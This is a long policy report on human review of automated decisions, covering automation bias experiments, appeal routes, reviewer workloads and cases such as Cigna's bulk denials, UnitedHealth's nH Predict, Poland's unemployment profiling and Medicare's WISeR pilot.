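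A compulsory stage also adds a point at which people can give up. DWP's researchers interviewed 37 PIP claimants, and several of those who had not requested a reconsideration were emotionally exhausted or thought it would change nothing. People who request one and lose have to begin a second challenge before anyone outside DWP sees their evidence.

In August 2026 an MP asked the government about the merits of a legal time limit. Sir Stephen Timms, the minister for social security and disability, replied in September that the government had no plans to introduce one. According to UK Parliament, he said the priority was to make the right decision, and that officials should take more time if they needed it to gather or consider evidence. This is a good reason not to force an official to decide on an incomplete file, but a time limit could instead let the claimant go to the tribunal if DWP had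 not finished after, say, six weeks. The official could keep working on the case in the meantime and settle it before the hearing.

Citizens Advice, a charity that helps nearly 900 people a day with PIP, wants reconsideration to correct more wrong decisions. In September the Timms Review (2026), a government-commissioned review of PIP that the minister co-chaired, proposed a framework for how officials make, review and correct decisions. It also proposed that assessors learn from reconsiderations and appeals. DWP's *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026) lists two recommendations that the government accepted when the final report came out on 24 November: a fast-track route for people with severe conditions and fewer unnecessary award reviews. Neither changes the appeal route. The government plans to publish detailed proposals in a White Paper in the new year.

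### Why organisations escalate cases

Organisations have good reasons not to let everyone who answers the phone change a decision.

Most people who contact a benefits office want to know when a payment will arrive or whether the right team has received a document. They do not need a new decision, and a chatbot can answer them outside office hours. If front-line staff and software handle these questions, the people who can decide cases have more time for disputes. The confidence scores in the example above save time in a similar way.

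Some disputes also need expertise. It can be hard to establish who owns the money in a joint account, especially if two people have paid in and taken out different amounts for years. A specialist who sees many of these cases will know which records to request and how the law treats such accounts.

Consistency is also a reason to limit who can change a decision. If every call handler could restore a payment, the result would depend on who answered the call. The federal objection to nurses' discretion in Arkansas had some merit, because two nurses could give different hours of care to people with the same needs. But a formula treats people consistently only on the factors it measures. Two people can give the same answers and need different amounts of care, for example because one lives with a relative who can help at night.

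Finally, escalation protects junior staff. An employee who can release money on her own may face threats from callers, requests from friends, attempts at fraud, and blame from her managers if she makes a mistake. It is fairer to give difficult decisions to someone with the training, pay and seniority to take responsibility for them.

These are all reasons to pass a case to someone better placed to decide it, but they do not justify a route on which nobody can decide. They are also compatible with giving front-line staff small, reversible powers. A call handler could keep a claim open for two weeks if the client is in hospital, or pause a cut until a specialist has read the file. A mistake would cost the agency at most two weeks of payments, and the specialist would still make the final decision.

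### What an escalation route needs

An escalated case must end with a named person who has the authority to decide it. The claimant may not need to know the name, since some staff have reason to fear harassment, but the organisation must be able to say who is responsible for her case today. A shared inbox does not meet this condition, and a panel that only makes recommendations meets it only if someone has to accept or reject them by a certain date. If a formula or policy prevents the responsible person from granting the claimant's request, that person should tell her so and identify who could change the rule. With that information, a client in Arkansas would have known early that she needed a lawyer more than another assessment.

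An appeal also needs a deadline, and a consequence if the organisation misses it. The case could go to an independent body, or the payment could resume until someone decides. Without a consequence, the organisation loses nothing by delaying, while the claimant may fall behind on her rent. The deadline should run from her first complaint, so that transferring the case can't extend it.

The person who decides the appeal needs the full file: the claimant's own words and documents, the data the software used, and the reasons for the first decision. Short notes and categories help sort complaints, but like "disputes savings figure", they often leave out the point in dispute. A chatbot can help by asking the claimant for bank statements and attaching them with the complete conversation, so that she does not have to explain everything again at each step.

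The affected person must also be able to start the process. If staff see only the cases that software selects, they may never learn of a mistake, and a front-line worker who decides which complaints to forward can block an appeal just as effectively. The organisation can still reject a request that is late or outside its powers, as long as a person with authority reads it first. If only the 120 people whom the software wrongly refused appealed, staff would have 120 cases to review on top of the current 1,000. Many people with correct decisions would appeal too, so the agency would need enough staff for more than 120 extra cases.

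An organisation can test its appeal route by following a sample of real complaints and recording who first had the power to change the outcome, how many days each complaint took to reach that person, and whether the evidence arrived with it. The White House's blueprint recommended publishing the average and longest waits for human review. The longest wait is especially useful because an average of completed cases leaves out complaints that never reach a decision-maker. For the same reason, the organisation should also count open complaints, starting with the oldest.

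## How reviewers respond to a machine's recommendation

A reviewer with decision authority and a complete file still has to decide how much weight to give the software's answer. Automation bias can lead the reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation (a commission error), for instance by ending the benefit of the claimant who shares an account with her brother. It can also lead the reviewer to miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an omission error). The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

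How often people agree with a system does not show whether they rely on it too much or too little. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendations. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls this a classic case of automation bias, but officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. To detect automation bias, researchers need cases where the recommendation is wrong, and they need an estimate of what people would have decided without it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers control the recommendations.

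### Two hiring experiments

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people in the US online to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who rejected that applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

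Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The moderate bias copied the average preference for White applicants that the researchers had measured in three language models, or reversed it. The results for the better-paid occupations were:

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White applicants | Chance that a participant chose more White applicants |
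|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. When the software had recommended only the other group, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to prefer White applicants.

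The software never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment does not show that people will interview a bad applicant because a machine recommends them. Someone with no preference among four good applicants loses nothing by letting the software break the tie. But this also explains how bias can survive human review, because each choice is defensible and the discrimination appears only in the totals, which a recruiter who reads one file at a time never sees. Most participants were not professional recruiters, though in an exploratory analysis hiring experience made no clear difference.

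Professionals followed the machine much less in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose an employee or borrower from each of 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had performed well. About a third decided without AI. The others saw grades from either a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality or a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

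The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the grades changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained.

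Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI every time. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted feedback on past decisions and better guidance on when to override.

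The two experiments are more alike than they look from the figures of 90% and 55%. Wilson and colleagues used nearly interchangeable applicants, so a recommendation could easily settle the choice. The pairs in the European experiment differed in education, income, age and interview score, and the professionals had just listed their own preferences. In both experiments, biased recommendations moved selections in the direction of the bias, so frequent overrides don't prove that a company's recruiters have removed the software's bias from their selections. But the European professionals knew only six facts about each applicant and had no documents to consult, so they had little evidence to prove a grade wrong.

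### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance programme to 125 caseworkers who advise benefit claimants at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, so that one caseworker's chatbot might be right 53% of the time and another's always right.

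On average the suggestions helped a great deal. The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% for caseworkers who had a chatbot. But wrong suggestions did serious damage, as the results for 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers show:

| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot |
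|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the unrounded results. A chatbot improves answers on average only if the gains from its right suggestions outweigh the losses from its wrong ones. The break-even accuracy is the loss from a wrong suggestion divided by the difference between the results after a right suggestion and after a wrong one. For easy questions, that is 45.3 divided by 55.7, or 81%. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time would raise accuracy on hard questions from 22% to about 60%, but on easy ones only from 75% to 77%.

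The 81% is a rough figure because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The calculation also assumes that caseworkers follow a good chatbot no more readily than a bad one. Gosciak and colleagues' findings support this assumption. Agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality, and caseworkers' opinions of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

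The same caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Telling staff to trust the software less would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Staff need a way to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but the caseworkers in the experiment had none because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. They spent a median of under 40 seconds on each question.

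In an office, a caseworker could open the policy manual, and she might not use the chatbot at all. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a companion report, found that use of the real chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. An experiment that puts a suggestion beside every question may therefore overstate both the benefit and the harm. The experiment also tested people who help clients apply, not the officials who decide claims, who have more training in this one programme.

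### Following advice that fits a prejudice

Experiments from before the spread of chatbots had already found that people neither follow algorithms completely nor correct them reliably. In 2019, Green and Chen compared people who predicted defendants' behaviour with and without an algorithm's recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the recommendations made people more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. People who saw the recommendations wrongly labelled fewer Black and White defendants as risky, but the advice affected high-risk defendants differently depending on their race. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing the algorithm's advice.

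These results come from a laboratory, where the predictions did not affect whether anyone went to jail. Participants were also predicting future events, so they could not look up the right answer, whereas an official can check who paid money into a joint account.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) examined whether people follow advice more readily if it fits a stereotype. They asked participants in the Netherlands to assess teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency to follow advice when it confirms existing beliefs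 is called selective adherence.

The finding came from a test of members of the general public, although it is often cited as evidence about officials. When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They suggested that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

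Later research is also mixed. In the European hiring experiment, the professionals' own prejudices influenced their choices, and the AI neither strengthened nor weakened that influence. *Man and machine* reports that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that, in real sentencing, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from an algorithm's advice. A judge may have a good reason to consider a defendant's job, but a departure linked to race is much harder to justify. An agency that only counts overrides could miss a pattern in who benefits from them.

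### The call screeners who caught the errors

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the score for the risk that a child would later be removed from home was 18 or more.

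The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by reading them as zero, and had displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

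But they also used their own judgment. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families generally confirmed these choices, accepting more than half of the underestimated cases for services but only 15% of the others in that range.

The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They clearly investigated fewer of the overestimated cases only in the top range. When the tool displayed the "mandatory" label by mistake, they still investigated 57% of the reports, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. Many of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones. The recalculated score is itself a prediction, so a screener who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong.

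Unlike participants in the experiments, the screeners had heard the allegation themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. The caseworkers in Los Angeles could not look anything up, and the online recruiters had no evidence that favoured one good applicant over another. The screeners had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both access to the records and this experience contributed, but they could not vary either to find out how much.

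The tool displayed a score without the facts behind it, which may have helped too. If it had listed those facts, a screener might have noticed that a family's history was missing. But she might also have trusted the list and never opened the records.

### Why people defer

Agreeing with a machine's recommendation is usually less work than overriding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. In a benefits office, agreeing may take one click, while overriding takes a telephone call, a form and perhaps an awkward conversation with a manager. Quotas and sanctions can discourage overrides further.

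Anchoring also makes people defer, because a figure they see before forming their own view pulls their estimate towards it. A caseworker who opens a file headed "savings of £17,000, over the limit" may look for an excuse for the excess before asking whose money it is, even if she has not decided to trust the software. DWP's practice of hiding the risk score on Universal Credit advances guards against this.

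Finally, people may lose the skill to disagree. If software always reads the bank statements first, experienced staff get less practice at reading them, and new staff may never learn. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the effect of the effort needed to correct a suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people given fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would catch errors as well as those hired before it, but had no data on this. Their encouraging result may therefore apply only to a tool's first generation of users.

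### Judging before seeing the output

One remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the software's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. The reviewer can then compare her own judgement with the recommendation, and the agency has a record of what she thought before seeing it.

Making an initial judgement before seeing the AI's advice is an incomplete remedy, because people can still abandon a correct judgement when the AI disagrees. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and later made 560 assessments with AI advice. In 67 of these, they changed their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the other to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 right answers with wrong ones.

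Whether reviewers see the machine's recommendation before or after forming their own view may matter less if the advice is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups diagnosed cases better than doctors who used conventional resources. Having reviewers judge first also loses much of the time an agency hoped to save, because they have to read every file as if they had no software. The extra time is easier to justify for a decision to end someone's income than for a request to change an address.

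### Explanations and citations

Explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive, although many developers offer them as a safeguard. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), a study of baseball umpires, cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more AI recommendations, whether or not these were correct. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

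Citations can have the same effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When they judged that a citation supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Because this depended on the doctors' own judgment, the comparison wasn't randomized, and wrong answers with a plausible source may have been harder to spot. Still, a reviewer shouldn't treat a citation as a sign that someone has checked the answer.

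Showing how a system reached its answer may reduce unjustified distrust more than unjustified trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI that used tools and showed those steps with a version that did not. Measured aversion to correct answers was 4.6% with the tool-using version and 52.9% with the other, while over-reliance on incorrect answers was 23.9% and 27.4%. The aversion percentages come from only 5 and 37 cases.

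According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce reviewers' over-reliance on a machine's recommendation when checking the answer is easier than doing the whole task alone. For example, a link to the bank statement would let a caseworker see in a minute that the account has two holders.

An explanation might also warn reviewers about unfair treatment, and *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports this benefit in an experiment on parole decisions. However, it measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, and frequent agreement can reflect either misplaced trust or good advice. The European hiring experiment also gives reason for caution, because participants knew that the generic AI used gender and nationality but still followed it as readily as the fair one.

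### Training and written reasons

Job experience does not reliably protect reviewers from a machine's wrong recommendations. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience. In Los Angeles, caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their results.

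Some groups resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. After statistical adjustment, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Their military training may explain the difference, but the academy also selects its cadets, so the comparison can't show how a training course would affect an ordinary caseworker.

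Wilson and colleagues tested an intervention similar to workplace training. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between race and status, before they screened applicants. Their preference for Black or Hispanic applicants to better-paid jobs was about 13 percentage points higher than that of participants who took the test afterwards. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so employers have little basis for relying on the test to correct bias.

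Practice with a flawed tool may not teach people to disregard its bad recommendations. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers report an experiment in which people failed to learn this even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

A more promising kind of training would use the deployer's own past errors. Reviewers would decide real closed cases, some with a wrong recommendation, and then learn the right answer and which document proved it. This would give them the feedback that the European professionals said they lacked. None of the experiments described here tested such a course, but an agency could test one by training half its reviewers first and then giving all of them the same test cases.

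The effect of requiring written reasons is just as uncertain. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* cites Lerner and Tetlock's finding that accountability can either reduce or amplify bias, depending on the conditions under which people expect to justify themselves. A reviewer who expects her manager to question only overrides has a reason to agree with the software.

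If an agency requires reasons only for an override, disagreeing takes more work than approving, and extra work discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment. Colorado's August draft avoided this by requiring reasons whether the reviewer approved or changed the result.

### Review on appeal

Nearly all of this research is about review before a decision takes effect, or about advice to someone making the first decision, and the affected person usually has no part in either. On appeal, the reviewer judges whether the claimant's new evidence is enough to overturn the recommendation, rather than whether the recommendation looks right.

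There is reason to expect better results on appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that people can consider relevant facts outside the fixed set a model uses. The Allegheny screeners did something similar when they used the call and the original records. A claimant could make this easier for the reviewer by identifying the disputed assumption in a letter.

An appeal reviewer may also do worse. She may see both the software's output and a colleague's decision that agreed with it, which could anchor her more strongly. She may regard the claimant's evidence as self-serving. Selective adherence could also affect whom she believes, so that the same bank statement persuades her when it comes from one claimant but not from another.

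Research on correcting decisions after they are made has looked closely at sport, where the machine reviews the human. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) studies professional tennis, where the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system can overturn an umpire's call, and finds that this review was associated with changes in umpires' initial calls. Similarly, a caseworker who expects a tribunal to ask who owns the money might ask first, or she might take less care because she expects someone else to catch her mistakes. But a tennis ball lands either in or out, and Hawk-Eye can settle which in seconds, so this research provides little evidence about how an official weighs a letter against a score.

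A direct experiment would not be hard to design. An agency could give appeal officers copies of closed cases in which the right answer is known, and randomly vary whether each file includes the software's output and whether it includes the claimant's evidence. If officers with the evidence reversed fewer wrong decisions when they also saw the output, the agency would know the output was making them discount good evidence. In some cases, the software would have to be right and the claimant's evidence weak, because otherwise an officer who believed every claimant would get a perfect score.

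## Time, targets and pressure on reviewers

In the experiments, researchers set the time limits and no participant answered to a manager. In an office, managers control both the workload and the rewards. They can give a reviewer full authority to change decisions but assign her so many cases, or judge her by such targets, that she hardly ever uses that authority.

### Minutes per case

Suppose a reviewer at a benefits agency has six hours a day for cases, after breaks, meetings and messages, and needs two minutes to read a page properly. The file for the claimant with the joint account contains her one-page letter, a two-page decision and 12 pages of bank statements, so reading all of it takes half an hour.

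| Cases a day | Minutes per case | What the reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | The whole file |
| 40 | 9 | The decision, the letter and one page of bank statements |
| 120 | 3 | The letter |

Even with 12 cases a day, the reviewer has no time to phone the claimant. With 120 cases a day, she can read that half the money belongs to the claimant's brother, but she has no time to check the deposits that would prove it.

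Overrides make the problem worse because changing a decision takes longer than confirming it. Suppose the reviewer needs three minutes to confirm a decision and 20 to change one, since she has to find the deposits, work out the new payment and write her reasons. If her quota is 100 cases a day, confirming them all takes 300 minutes and leaves 60 minutes of a six-hour day. Each override takes an extra 17 minutes, so she has time for three. If five of the 100 decisions are wrong, she must miss her quota or leave two people with the wrong result, even if she spots all five errors immediately. At 120 cases she has no time for any overrides, so she is under pressure to agree with the software even if no manager tells her to.

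### Denials signed in bulk

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial in a system called PXDX, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The system checked whether Cigna accepted the test or procedure on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim went to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records and signed the denials in batches, and one former doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

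Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each but more than 10,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work, at five minutes each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so these doctors had the authority the rules call for. They also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases.

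One of Dopke's denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor, and the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test was justified.

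Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. This distinction is fair, but patients whose claims are rejected still get the bill for their treatment.

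The reviews were so short because of cost. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The saving was roughly $135 per claim, so an ordinary review of each one could have cost more than it saved. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said reviewing every rejection manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

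Muney has a point about cheap claims, because a fixed list can be a reasonable way to stop payment for unnecessary tests. But a company that relies on the list alone should say that the decision was automatic, since a doctor's signature implies that someone with medical training considered the case. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

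### Targets tied to the prediction

A target can also reward staff for agreeing with the software, whatever their workload. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers telling clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide".

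If the tool predicts 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so an employee who had to meet that target for each patient could not approve even one extra day. If the target applied to her average, she could approve 20 extra days in total across 100 patients with 20-day predictions. She would have to offset any more with patients who left earlier than predicted. In either case, a doctor with formal power to depart from the prediction would have a strong reason not to.

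Nobody has yet proved in court that UnitedHealth used the tool this way. Former patients and the families of patients who died brought a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota in 2023. Federal law displaced several of their claims, but the claims for breach of contract survived, according to a March 2026 order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the question is whether the company kept that promise.

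UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and objected to a question about who developed the tool because it rested on that "faulty premise". The court left that dispute for later, but ordered the company to hand over relevant evidence, including documents on whether nH Predict was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations. The plaintiffs will not get the source code. Giving priority to the documents seems right, since the code would show how the tool predicts a length of stay but not what happened to an employee who disagreed with the prediction.

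The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the allegation, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as the tool, so we can't tell from the increase how much the predictions contributed. In September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

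### Overrides that leave a trace

From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor interviewed the person and entered the other 16. About a third of people landed in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they could not appeal.

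Counsellors could change the result, and 49.3% of them had done so at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. They had to type a justification for each change, and the software warned them that it registered all changes. The ministry could then check them. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and also feared repercussions from supervisors.

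In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the counsellor's questions. In 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

The low override rate is a concern because there was reason to doubt the profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work. Many offices therefore had staff who doubted the tool but still left its results unchanged.

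The 0.58% also understates how much the counsellors influenced the results. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor said she sometimes ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person because employers did not want someone without an address. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. So counsellors still used their judgement, but mostly while entering answers, when they did not have to justify it and the unemployed person could not see it. Making overrides difficult may just move discretion to a step that the agency does not monitor.

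*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) traces frontline oversight in Poland to the influence of policy, organisation, profession and technology. Removing the warning from the screen would have dealt only with technology. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system on other grounds, because the government rather than parliament had decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

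### Contractors paid for denials

A current public programme in the United States pays private reviewers according to the outcome of their reviews. In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, started WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot in six states. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors can request approval before treatment or have their claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six technology companies assess the requests with the help of AI.

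The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment when it rejects a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria. The amount depends on the average cost of the service, a payment rate and the company's quality score. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot, reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* that companies can keep up to 25% of the savings, and that CMS's actuary warned that they had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

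CMS has a serious argument for the pilot. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so doctors have their own incentive to provide too many. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on services of little value in 2022. It also cites an evaluation that found no harm to patients' access to care or quality of care from an earlier approval requirement for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips.

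The pilot also has safeguards. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a rejected request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician, and the company pays to process each resubmission. The company is paid only once per patient for a given service, and receives nothing for a denial overturned on appeal. CMS audits the decisions and can remove a company that makes too many mistakes.

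The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. They show that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%. After a 10% cut to its payment for each denial, a company still earns more overall if careless reviews produce over 11% more denials that nobody overturns. After a 5% cut, it needs just over 5% more. This calculation leaves out processing costs and the risk of removal from the pilot, which may be the stronger deterrent. But once a company has the lowest score, another wrong denial doesn't reduce its payments any further under this part of the formula.

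The records show two companies rejected more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, rejected more than it approved. A request to one of the companies went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects a response within 72 hours. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan to correct its delays. EFF lists similar plans or requests for information involving four of the six companies.

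Some of this came from a rushed launch rather than from the payment formula. A month before the start, another company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. It thereby gave up the chance to earn anything from denials.

A high number of denials also doesn't prove they were wrong, because CMS chose these services for their history of waste and fraud. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that use of the services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with the others. The researchers could not tell how much of the missing treatment patients had needed. Independent clinicians could help answer this by reviewing a random sample of denials. They should also see how long the company's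 clinician spent on each one, because a rule that a clinician must review every denial does not prevent reviews as brief as Cigna's.

In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR, according to the National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The pilot was still running in November.

### Fewer examiners, the same standards

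The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) assured a House hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. At the same hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and "routinely punishes its employees for not meeting production standards". FedScoop reports that she also said the new tools often produce incorrect information, leaving examiners feeling like unpaid software testers.

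Budzinski is an opposition politician, and her account does not establish how many minutes an examiner has for each claim. But her account and the department's statement can both be true, because an employee can make every decision and still lack the time to question what the software put in the file.

AI could also give examiners more time to read records, provided managers don't raise quotas to use up the time saved. Suppose an examiner spends 40 minutes collecting records for a claim and 20 minutes reading them, and software cuts the collection to 10 minutes. If she still has an hour per claim, she can spend 50 minutes reading. If her managers double her quota, she has half an hour per claim and still only 20 minutes for reading, some of which she may now need for checking the software's work.

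### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who signs a decision she had no time to examine may be blamed if it is wrong. Van Terheyden suspected Dopke of carelessness because the letter he received carried her signature. But Cigna had drawn up the list, designed a process that left out the patient file and sent out the monthly scorecards.

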